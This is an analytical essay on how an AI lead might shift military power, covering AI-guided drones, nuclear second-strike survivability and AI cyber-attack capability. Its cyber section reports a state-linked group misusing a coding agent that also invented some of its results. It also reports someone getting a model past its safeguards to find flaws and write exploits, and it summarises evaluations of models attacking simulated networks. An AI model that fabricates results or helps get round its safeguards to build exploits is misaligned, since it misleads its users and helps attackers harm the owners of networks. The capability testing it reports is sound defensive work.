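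AI can guide a drone over the last few hundred metres to its target. The pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the screen. Software on the drone then tracks the image until impact, even if the radio link fails. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated that such guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At $600 a drone and a 15% hit rate, each hit costs about $4,000. If guidance added $200 to the price and raised the hit rate to 75%, each hit would cost about $1,070. The higher hit rates may not last, though, because both sides keep changing their countermeasures.

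Getting the software to find its own targets is much harder. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. Biddle's old advice to hide therefore still seems to work against the software on a cheap drone. It works less well against human pilots, who can search one tree line for an hour, and Ukraine trains thousands of them.

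Arquilla writes that Russian troops have recently gained ground more slowly than the British did at the Somme in 1916. He partly credits AI drones, which seems fair, but mines, artillery, Western weapons and intelligence, and Russia's own poor tactics also slowed the advance. Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the war looked more like a development of twentieth-century fighting than a revolution, though he wrote before first-person-view (FPV) drones became so common.

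None of this needed a frontier model. The guidance software runs on small, cheap chips, and Ukraine's main advantage has been how quickly it adapts. Its drone units earn points for hits they confirm on video and spend them on new equipment, so successful designs spread in weeks. This is close to what Horowitz's theory predicts for a cheap innovation that demands a lot of organisational change. The Ukrainian example is encouraging only for weak states that can reorganise an army during a war.

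### Can cheap weapons protect the weaker side?

Many people conclude from Iran and Ukraine that cheap autonomous weapons favour the weak. An Iranian Shahed attack drone costs perhaps $35,000, while the Patriot interceptors that defenders have sometimes used against it cost about $4 million each. Ukraine has almost no navy, yet its missiles and explosive sea drones drove the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea.

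Richer states can buy cheap weapons too, and more of them. Russia copied the Shahed drone, built its own factory for it, and sent 810 drones and decoys against Ukraine in a single night in September 2025. The United States also copied it, at about $35,000 each, and had a squadron in the Middle East by December 2025. China makes most of the world's small drones and many of the motors, batteries and magnets used in drones made elsewhere. In a long war with China, a small neighbour might struggle to buy parts at all.

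A simple model shows how much numbers can matter. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester considered two forces in which every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers on each side, and *a* and *b* the rate at which one unit on each side destroys enemies. Losses then follow

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*,

which means that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the fight, and the side with the larger term wins. Numbers count as a square. A force outnumbered ten to one needs weapons a hundred times as effective to break even.

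The result changes if the units are hidden and the enemy has to fire into a general area. Ten times the effectiveness is then enough to offset ten times the numbers, because extra hidden units also give the enemy more to hit. Open fights between drone swarms would be closer to the first case, and fights between dispersed infantry in a forest would be closer to the second. If AI made everything easy to find, wars would move towards the first case, which favours the side with more weapons. A state that led in AI and also had bigger factories would have the advantage in both effectiveness and numbers.

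Weaker states still have an advantage because they usually need to achieve less. An invader has to advance, supply its troops and hold the ground it takes, while a defender mostly has to stop it, and large numbers of drones on both sides make movement dangerous. So a state can produce fewer weapons than its enemy and still keep its territory. Its cities are still vulnerable, because the stronger side can send cheap long-range drones at power stations every night without moving any troops.

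The leverage a state gets from cheap drones also depends on its geography. Iran's drones gave it leverage because tankers, Gulf oil terminals and American bases were within range. Paraguay could buy the same drones but would have no comparable targets within range.

### Is today's AI strong enough to test the argument?

People who believe an AI lead would be decisive can reply that Iran and Ukraine are weak evidence against them, because AI itself was still too limited. It helped an existing air force pick targets for existing bombs. It did not invent a new weapon, multiply missile production or supply an army of machines, and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI doing all of these things. For Iran, the reply is weaker if it rests on the gap being too small, because the United States was about as far ahead in AI as one state can be ahead of another today.

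On this reading, the Iran war cannot refute the claim that superintelligence would be decisive, but it does count against a more modest claim, popular in the Pentagon at the start of 2026, that doing the existing steps faster would be enough. Arquilla describes an Air Force goal of 1,000 targets an hour. American forces in Iran ran short of useful targets at about 500 a day, so it is hard to see how the extra speed would have helped.

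*The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) offers a less comforting explanation for the American failure. It argues that AI strongly favours major powers, other things being equal, but puts outdated armed forces at a disadvantage. On this view, the United States did badly in Iran, as Russia did in Ukraine, because it attached new technology to an old institution. If so, Iran was lucky in its opponent, and a great power that reorganised around AI would be much more dangerous. The explanation fits Horowitz's theory, but it is too easy to apply after the fact, since almost any defeat of a rich army can be blamed on obsolescence. It also doesn't address whether military force could have achieved America's aims. A modernised American force might have hit more launchers and fewer schools and still had no way to make Iran's leaders accept its terms.

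AI's ability to find hidden weapons matters more than how many targets it can process. After thousands of strikes and nine months of surveillance, Iran was still launching missiles and drones, so American sensors and software had not found all the important targets. If a later system could find nearly all of an enemy's launchers, drone workshops and boats within a few days, a state like Iran would lose its ability to hit back, and therefore most of its reason to refuse demands.

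## Whether nuclear weapons would still protect a weaker state

Iran had to launch missiles and drones for months to keep hurting its enemies. A nuclear-armed state could do far more damage with the few weapons that survived an attack, and its enemies would know this before attacking. A state that led in AI could dominate a nuclear-armed state only if it could find or stop nearly all of that state's nuclear weapons.

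### Why a few surviving weapons are enough

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the side with more soldiers and factories had a large advantage. A country with nuclear missiles can destroy those cities without defeating the army first. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's. Fearon argues that North Korea can deter an invasion alone because it has nuclear weapons. Without them, it would be almost helpless against a determined major power unless it had a committed ally.

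Fearon compares a war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poor country can win if it cares more about what is at stake. Its weapons therefore protect it best when its government or its main territory is in danger. They help much less in a trade dispute, because nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over tariffs.

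In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker can destroy the weapons before anyone launches them (a counterforce strike), cut the links that carry the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight. Missile silos are the easiest targets because they never move and a nearly direct hit will destroy them. A weaker state's ability to retaliate therefore depends mainly on submarines and missiles carried by trucks.

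### Submarines

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies hunt submarines mostly by listening for them. Modern boats are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites the accident as a sign of how hard modern submarines are to detect.

Submarines have been easier to find in the past. During the Cold War, American microphones on the seabed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain picked up Soviet boats on their way to the open Atlantic. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, later recalled that his staff "could do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines, and that an American attack submarine followed each one at sea. But in 2018, a retired naval intelligence officer told Congress that the United States could not be sure of finding even China's relatively noisy boats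 in a crisis. A country's submarines can evidently be vulnerable for years and then become safe again.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could make submarines vulnerable again. Radar satellites might spot the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellite lasers could detect submarines at depths of up to about 200 metres, and underwater drones could follow them once they were found. An article from City St George's, a London university, adds that ordinary internet cables on the seabed could work as enormous microphones. AI would combine these weak signals and steer the drones. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a state with a big enough AI lead could build such a network in two to four years.

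Each of these methods has physical limits. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector that works at 6 km, as a Chinese one reportedly did in 2017, would have to be a thousand times as sensitive to work at 60 km. Lasers can't penetrate cloud or sea ice, and wakes are harder to spot when a submarine moves slowly at depth.

Better software can't fully overcome the noise of the ocean either. If the operators make a sonar system more sensitive, it picks up fainter submarines but also produces more false alarms, and Stefanick explains that enough false alarms will make tracking impossible even with unlimited computing power. The target also moves. Suppose that searchers need a time *T* to sweep an area once. A submarine can slip into water they have already searched, so under a simple model the chance of finding it after time *t* is

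1 − e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>.

The chance reaches 95% after three times as long as a single sweep, and 99% after 4.6 times as long. More sensors shorten *T*, but the chance never reaches 100%.

In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the main technologies proposed for detecting submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar improves detection. The improvement is gradual, and Sanchez considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Warmer seas may also make submarines harder to detect, since sonar ranges shrank in most of the areas studied in the simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024).

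The defender can also search for the hunters. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in waters near home, where their own aircraft, ships and seabed sensors can protect them. If the defender finds hunters at a rate *a*, and a hunter finds missile submarines at a rate *b*, the chance that the defender finds the hunter before it finds a missile submarine is *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* four times as large as *b*, that chance is 80%. If AI let the hunter find submarines ten times faster without helping the defender, it would fall to 29%. Stefanick expects sensing to improve on both sides in parallel, but a large gap in AI capability would break that assumption.

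To show how badly plans could go wrong, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made as much progress as it would in a century at the earlier rate. The last of the US Navy's twelve new Columbia-class submarines would then enter service facing sensors about fifty years ahead of those expected when it retires.

This is only an illustration, and ten times as much research would not necessarily make the sea ten times easier to see through. Still, a century of research might produce a method that nobody has thought of. Sanchez and Stefanick could only assess known methods, so their conclusions are more reliable for the next decade or two of ordinary progress than for an intelligence explosion.

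### What 99% certainty is worth

Suppose a state has six submarines at sea, and an attacker can destroy each one with probability 0.99. If each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of destroying all six is 0.99<sup>6</sup>, or about 94%. That leaves roughly one chance in 17 that at least one survives, and Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If the attacker's chance against each submarine is 0.95, the chance of destroying all six falls to about 74%.

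The outcomes probably wouldn't be independent, because the attacker would use the same sensors and software against every boat. In the extreme case, the whole attack would succeed or fail depending on one hidden flaw. The chance of complete success would then be 99%, which looks better for the attacker, but a failure would leave all six boats at sea.

This distinction matters if the attacker also has a missile shield. If each boat's survival is independent, a failed attack nearly always leaves just one, and the chance that two or more survive is about one in 700. A shield that could stop one boat's missiles would then remove most of the danger to the attacker. It would help little if the boats shared a flaw, because either none or all six would survive.

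### Missiles on trucks

Russia, China and North Korea also put long-range missiles on large trucks. *AI and ISR* notes that hiding a missile has always been cheaper than armouring it. A truck can be hidden in a tunnel, under a bridge or beneath netting. In peacetime, though, Russia and China keep their trucks in garrisons at known locations. Pimpale argues that if an attack came without warning, a few submarines at sea would be the only weapons whose positions the attacker didn't know.

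AI could probably help more with finding missile trucks than submarines. Trucks are visible from above, and the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives developers pictures to train their software on. Pimpale thinks existing technology would allow a network of radar satellites to follow trucks across a whole country, at night and through clouds.

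Finding a mobile launcher helps an attacker only if the launcher is still there when the warhead arrives. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a launcher moving at 60 km/h could reach any point within 30 km, a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in ten minutes, which would shrink the circle to about 310 square kilometres. Roads limit where the launcher can go, but doubling its speed would quadruple the area.

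A state without advanced AI can do a lot to make its mobile forces harder to find. It can build decoy trucks and cover roads with netting or metal mesh that blocks radar. Pimpale thinks it could do this within months, but notes that a long network of tunnels would turn a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) suggests that the technologies that threaten mobile forces might also help protect them, through better deception, communications and warning of attack.

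### Command networks

An attacker could prevent a nuclear launch without destroying the missiles by disabling the command network that orders them to launch. But the American network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and aircraft, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. AI does not help much against a deep bunker, because an attacker may be unable to destroy it even if they already know where it is.

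AI is most likely to help an attacker through hacking. Nuclear networks are usually cut off from the internet, but the Stuxnet computer worm reached Iranian centrifuges that were also cut off. The attacker would struggle to test its software, however, because trying it on the real network could look like the start of a war. Fearon suggests that states isolate their networks more rigorously and use printed tables of random codes that no computer can reach.

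Even a successful attack on the command network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order the commander to fire if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure that its forces would retaliate even if its leaders were dead. Pimpale doesn't expect an attack on command links to stop retaliation. He guesses that killing a country's leaders would delay its response by about ten minutes, which an attacker could use to destroy more silos.

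### Missile defence and its cost

The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with roughly a 55% chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale. Firing four at one warhead raises the chance of stopping it to about 96%, if the shots are independent. At four per warhead, the United States could target only eleven of the well over a thousand warheads Russia has ready to use, and the chance of stopping all eleven would be about 63%.

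AI could help interceptors tell real warheads from decoys. But developers would need data on the enemy's decoys, and the enemy could spoil that data by staging misleading missile tests. Winter-Levy cites a possible American missile defense system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years. It might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

Pimpale's solution is to put about 100,000 interceptors in space. So many are needed because they orbit the Earth, and only a few are close enough to any launch site at a given moment. The blog essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 of them. If the number needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles, 100,000 interceptors could stop about sixty such missiles launched together from one place. That might be enough to stop the missiles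 from one surviving submarine, but not a large arsenal that survived a first strike.

Such a shield would also have to be affordable, so Pimpale's case depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other side spends to counter it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so a weaker state can defeat a shield by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the weaker state would have to spend ten dollars for every dollar the stronger state spent.

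Pimpale's example needs interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but he predicts that AI will make military hardware only about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. If interceptors became ten times cheaper, each would cost as much as a missile, and the leading state would still need several for each warhead and more for the decoys.

He also looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28–48% of their spending, administration and sales 21–22%, and producing and launching rockets the remaining 31–51%. If AI made everything except production and launches free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three.

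Pimpale replies that production also includes a lot of office work, and that some components are expensive mainly because of design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Tenfold savings therefore seem possible for some equipment, but a hundredfold saving on a complete interceptor is much harder to believe unless AI also transforms factories. The argument also depends on the weaker state's costs staying the same, though that state may be able to download an AI model only months behind the best.

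Nuclear weapons also don't have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear bombs into an enemy's cities in advance, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against its airfields. AI might help police find such bombs, but a government could never be sure they had found them all.

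### How sure would an attacker need to be?

Fearon's main objection to a disarming strike is that thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt. Nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire nuclear force, whereas engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it work every day. The attacker would have to rely on simulations built partly on guesses about the enemy's secrets. If an AI system estimated a 99.9% chance of success, the president would have no good way to check that estimate.

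One can still imagine an AI that solves every problem physics allows it to solve. Fearon thinks this makes the debate useless, because no countermeasure could ever be good enough. He also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that if the defender uses enough deception, even a superintelligent computer may be unable to combine all the necessary sensor data. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

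How much certainty an attacker needs depends on how much damage it will accept. Many scholars think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, since the rest could still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. This is a political judgement that better technology can't settle. A leader who already expected a nuclear war might be tempted to attack first if technology improved the odds, even if a perfect strike was still well out of reach.

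Pimpale thinks more accurate missiles would also weaken moral objections to a first strike. They could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, which he estimates could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders would still fear retaliation, but some might find the attack easier to justify.

The state with stronger AI might not have to attack. Pimpale describes a state that openly shows its new abilities and waits for its rival to give in. The weaker state's leaders would not know how many of their nuclear weapons would survive an attack. If they thought none would, they might accept demands that they could safely have refused.

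### How much time the weaker side would have

Winter-Levy argues that the outcome depends on whether the leader can turn AI progress into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. Rough estimates of how long the main steps would take suggest that the weaker side could do some useful things quickly.

| Step | Who would take it | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Hide launchers with netting, mesh tunnels and decoys | Weaker state | Months (Pimpale) |
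| Put new types of surveillance satellite into orbit | Leader | At least one or two years (Pimpale) |
| Build a network able to find most missile submarines | Leader | Two to four years (Pimpale) |
| Build the "Golden Dome" missile shield | United States | Three years, by an official estimate (*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*) |
| Bring new submarines into service | Either side | Five to seven years at best, even with very advanced AI (Pimpale) |

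Several of the reassuring arguments depend on the weaker state having this time. Decoys, extra missiles and new ways to deliver a bomb help only once they are built. Stefanick's forecast holds only if the defender's sensors keep improving along with the attacker's. Fearon discusses delays mainly in relation to conventional missiles, but a navy that needs five years to replace its submarines has the same problem.

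An attacker would also face obstacles that a sudden lead in AI would not remove. It could not rehearse the strike, ocean noise would still make submarines hard to detect, and British submarines already carry letters from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if a strike destroys the government. A large enough lead might eventually let the attacker find ways around the noise.

The weaker state also has to notice the danger. It can see a rival launch thousands of satellites and start preparing long before they are all in orbit. But Winter-Levy points out that if the rival finds a much better way to analyse images it already has, outsiders may not know. Missile trucks are probably the weapons most exposed to such a secret breakthrough.

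A frightened state might also choose a quick but dangerous remedy, such as preparing to launch as soon as its sensors report an attack. In 1983, Soviet sensors reported American missiles that did not exist, and a nuclear war may have been avoided only because the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, did not believe them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects states to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear systems when they are confident that their weapons would survive an attack. Treaties currently give states little reason for that confidence. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, notes that New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 and that Washington has since failed to engage constructively with Moscow or Beijing on nuclear arms.

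*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would mainly give a weaker state time, which would help little unless the state could build up its own AI. It therefore predicts that China will keep its deterrent against the United States, while Russia has a large arsenal but almost no AI industry to help it adapt. The small nuclear powers are in the most danger. Britain, for example, has only four missile submarines and often has just one at sea. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each submarine at sea, the chance that at least one would survive to retaliate would be 1% with one at sea and about 6% with six.

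A state with stronger AI might also avoid a nuclear crisis by making many small demands, none of them worth a war. Winter-Levy doubts this would work well, because sanctions and cyber attacks have a poor record of forcing nuclear powers to give up things they care about deeply. It could still work on matters they care about less.

### States without nuclear weapons

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. About thirty others rely on a promise that the United States will defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. They have reason to doubt that promise, because keeping it could lead to the destruction of American cities. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked John F. Kennedy whether America would trade New York for Paris, and France went on to build its own nuclear force.

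An AI gap could make these guarantees stronger or weaker. If the United States could destroy most of China's missiles and intercept many of the rest, it would risk less by defending Japan, and China would have more reason to expect it to do so. If China had the lead, the American promise would be harder to believe. A stronger guarantee would also leave an ally that already depended on American AI with even less power to refuse American demands.

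A security promise protects a state much less if it does not include a commitment to fight. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, which it did not fully control, in return for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014. Britain and the United States sent Ukraine weapons and money but did not go to war for it.

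Fearon's argument doesn't cover states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally. He expects AI to help defenders more than attackers on most battlefields, but he thinks whoever first uses AI well in war could sometimes seize territory from a state without nuclear weapons. His example is the drones that helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

A weaker state has an obvious reason to want nuclear weapons, since they may deter an attack. The United States has attacked Iran, which had none, but has not attacked North Korea since that country first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later Western air forces helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. In South Korea, which the United States has promised to defend, polls regularly find that around seven in ten people want their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

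Building a bomb usually takes years, during which a state is vulnerable to a preventive attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 to keep those countries from getting nuclear weapons. A rival with better AI might discover a secret programme sooner, from satellite images, purchases and intercepted messages. The first few bombs would not provide a reliable second strike either. If a new nuclear state had three launchers and an attacker could destroy each one with probability 0.95, independently, the attacker would have an 86% chance of destroying them all. The 14% chance that at least one survived might deter an attack over a minor dispute, but perhaps not one by an enemy that feared a much larger arsenal later.

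Fearon thinks AGI might make nuclear weapons easier to build, though a state would still need uranium or plutonium and the large plants that produce it. He also suggests that the leading AI states might cooperate to stop AI from spreading the means to make other weapons of mass destruction, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons. Both helped draft the 1968 treaty that bars most countries from having nuclear weapons. The United States and China could likewise agree to keep weaker states from getting them, even while competing over almost everything else.

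## Cyber attack, cyber defence and access to the best models

Nuclear weapons do little to prevent most cyber attacks, so even a nuclear-armed state has to rely mainly on networks that are hard to break into and quick to repair.

The offence–defence balance is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending against the attack. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientist Rebecca Slayton, who argues that in cyber conflict this balance depends on what each organisation must spend to build and manage the necessary skills. A large bank and a small town's water company may run the same software and face the same attacker, but only the bank can afford a security team that works all night. Slayton finds it too simple to assume, as many people do, that the balance favours attackers because they need to find only one of the many ways in that a defender must guard.

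### Finding flaws and fixing them

Attackers often get in through a mistake in a program's code. A model that can find these mistakes in a large program is just as useful to the program's owner, because both sides are looking for the same thing. The attacker then has to write an exploit, which is software that uses the flaw to break in, while the defender has to write a patch that removes the flaw, check that it breaks nothing else, and get every user to install it. AI can speed up the writing on both sides, but it can't do much about the disruption when installing a patch means switching off a factory or a hospital scanner.

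A published patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including machines at more than thirty English hospital trusts. The US National Security Agency had found the flaw years earlier and kept it secret for its own use.

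Suppose an attacker needs 10 days to turn a new patch into an exploit, and a hospital needs 30 days to install the patch. The hospital is then vulnerable for 20 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the hospital is vulnerable for 29 days, even though its staff are no slower than before.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when attackers and defenders both invest more, this can help attackers at first and defenders later. In a land invasion, a few extra troops on each side may help the invader, because the defender still can't cover the whole border and the invader can pick a gap. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the border, further growth on both sides helps the defender.

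The search for software flaws could work in a similar way. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability *p*, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability *q*. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws the attacker can expect to use is

100 × *p* × (1 − *q*).

If both sides find 10% of the flaws, the attacker has 9 to use. If both find half, the attacker has 25. If both find 90%, the attacker has 9 again, and at 99% it has about 1. Better AI for everyone could therefore make networks less safe before it made them safer. But if the attacker finds 90% and the defender only 50%, the attacker has 45 flaws to use, more than in any of the cases where both sides find the same share.

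This calculation is too optimistic about defenders in two ways. It assumes that they fix a flaw as soon as they find it, which WannaCry's victims did not. It also assumes that the number of flaws stays at 100, although programmers keep adding code. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little coding knowledge now use AI to write software that ends up in company systems. But the calculation is too pessimistic if both sides use the same model, because they will tend to find the same flaws. A defender who got the model first could fix many of them before the attacker started looking.

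### How good models are at hacking

In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Woodward and Rogoyski call this the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyber attack at scale outside a laboratory. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but only a few of the break-ins succeeded. The AI also invented some of its results, so the hackers had to check them.

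In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a measure of AI models' progress at cyber attacks, based on a realistic simulation of an attack on a company. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress to completing more than half the attack, and the number of steps they completed rose nearly sixfold. A full attempt cost about £65. No model completed the whole attack. The models were bad at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), and their attacks were fairly easy to detect.

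In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a small company. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model could exploit flaws on its own, doing work that would take human professionals days. Anthropic reported that it had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic considered the model too powerful for general release and set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in important software first.

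Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces part of the dispute to tests of an earlier version, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Many of the tests were also too easy to show a difference, because both models scored close to the maximum. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version took over the simulated company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had done before, in three of ten.

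Defenders have had successes too. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the database program SQLite that only attackers had known about, and programmers fixed it before anyone could use it. Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* that the British government uses frontier models to find flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to discover.

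In July 2026, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that any state could download (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They first gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, and measured how far it got towards a working exploit. Kimi scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026). The best models produced exploits that could run any code on the target for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi did so for none.

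The testers also tried Kimi on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos had been the first to take over. It has about twenty machines, and a human expert would need roughly twenty hours to complete the attack. Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would probably get less help from those models than the testers did.

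By December, Moonshot had released a better open-weight model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a model that Anthropic had released in June and still restricted, using new simulated networks with stronger security. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) gives the number of successes and puts the cost of each successful Kimi attack at about $42. The best closed models had improved too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the institute's hardest network, which its designers built without a deliberate way in.

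| Simulated network | Closed models | Chinese open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weak defences) | Best model: 7 of 10 attempts | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Doing Life (a small corporate network) | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Martin |
| Doing Life, harder version | Mythos 5: no successes | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 success | Martin |
| Zero Energy (stronger defences, no planted route) | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra: every completed run | Kimi K3.1 Pro: no successes | AISI, Martin |

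Open-weight models seem to be about half a year behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches a similar figure using a separate index. AISI thinks the gap has broadly held since July. Even with a steady gap, anyone willing to wait gets a much better hacking tool each year. The NCSC expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

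None of the simulated networks had people defending them, so the results are weak evidence of how a well-run bank would fare. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra against a range of targets. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not break into fully hardened systems. OpenAI's own assessment sounds more worrying. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, the company has rated Astra "Critical", a level that requires either working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems or a complete attack on a difficult target given only a general instruction. The assessments may differ partly because "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

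### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners living and working in the United States. Reports suggest that officials acted because someone had found a way around the safeguards and could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write exploits.

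Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Businesses that used them through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, some in the middle of a task. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy, because a government rather than the supplier had caused the interruption.

The government partly relented on 26 June. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a source who said that more than 100 American companies and institutions could now use Mythos 5. A second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees work with it. The same day, OpenAI said it would delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and give it only to a small group of vetted partners. Foreign customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards, after nineteen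 days without it. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American institutions.

The Commerce Department had published no criteria for the order and at first made no exception for allies. Its previous plan for controlling AI exports, issued under President Joe Biden in January 2025, had given eighteen close allies better access than other countries. President Trump's administration cancelled that plan in May 2025 without replacing it. In June 2026 a British hospital and a Russian intelligence agency therefore both needed a licence as foreign users, though the hospital would presumably have had a better chance of getting one.

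Even before the order, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have* (2026) described middle powers as anxious about what better models meant for their cybersecurity. After the withdrawal, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that another country might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the reaction to Europe's decision to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though the United States was an ally and let Europeans use GPS for free. The United States could still deny them GPS in a crisis, and no promise could entirely remove that worry.

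The order probably inconvenienced allies more than it stopped serious attackers. The spies Anthropic exposed in 2025 had used a commercial AI agent while hiding their purpose, and a licence rule would not reliably catch someone who also lied about their nationality. Only four months after the order, Moonshot released a model with similar hacking ability to Mythos 5, and it published the weights the next month. Sherman (2026) notes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than controls on physical goods. A few months' delay could still be valuable if defenders used the time to fix flaws, but the order also took the models away from many of those defenders.

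### Defending a network without the best models

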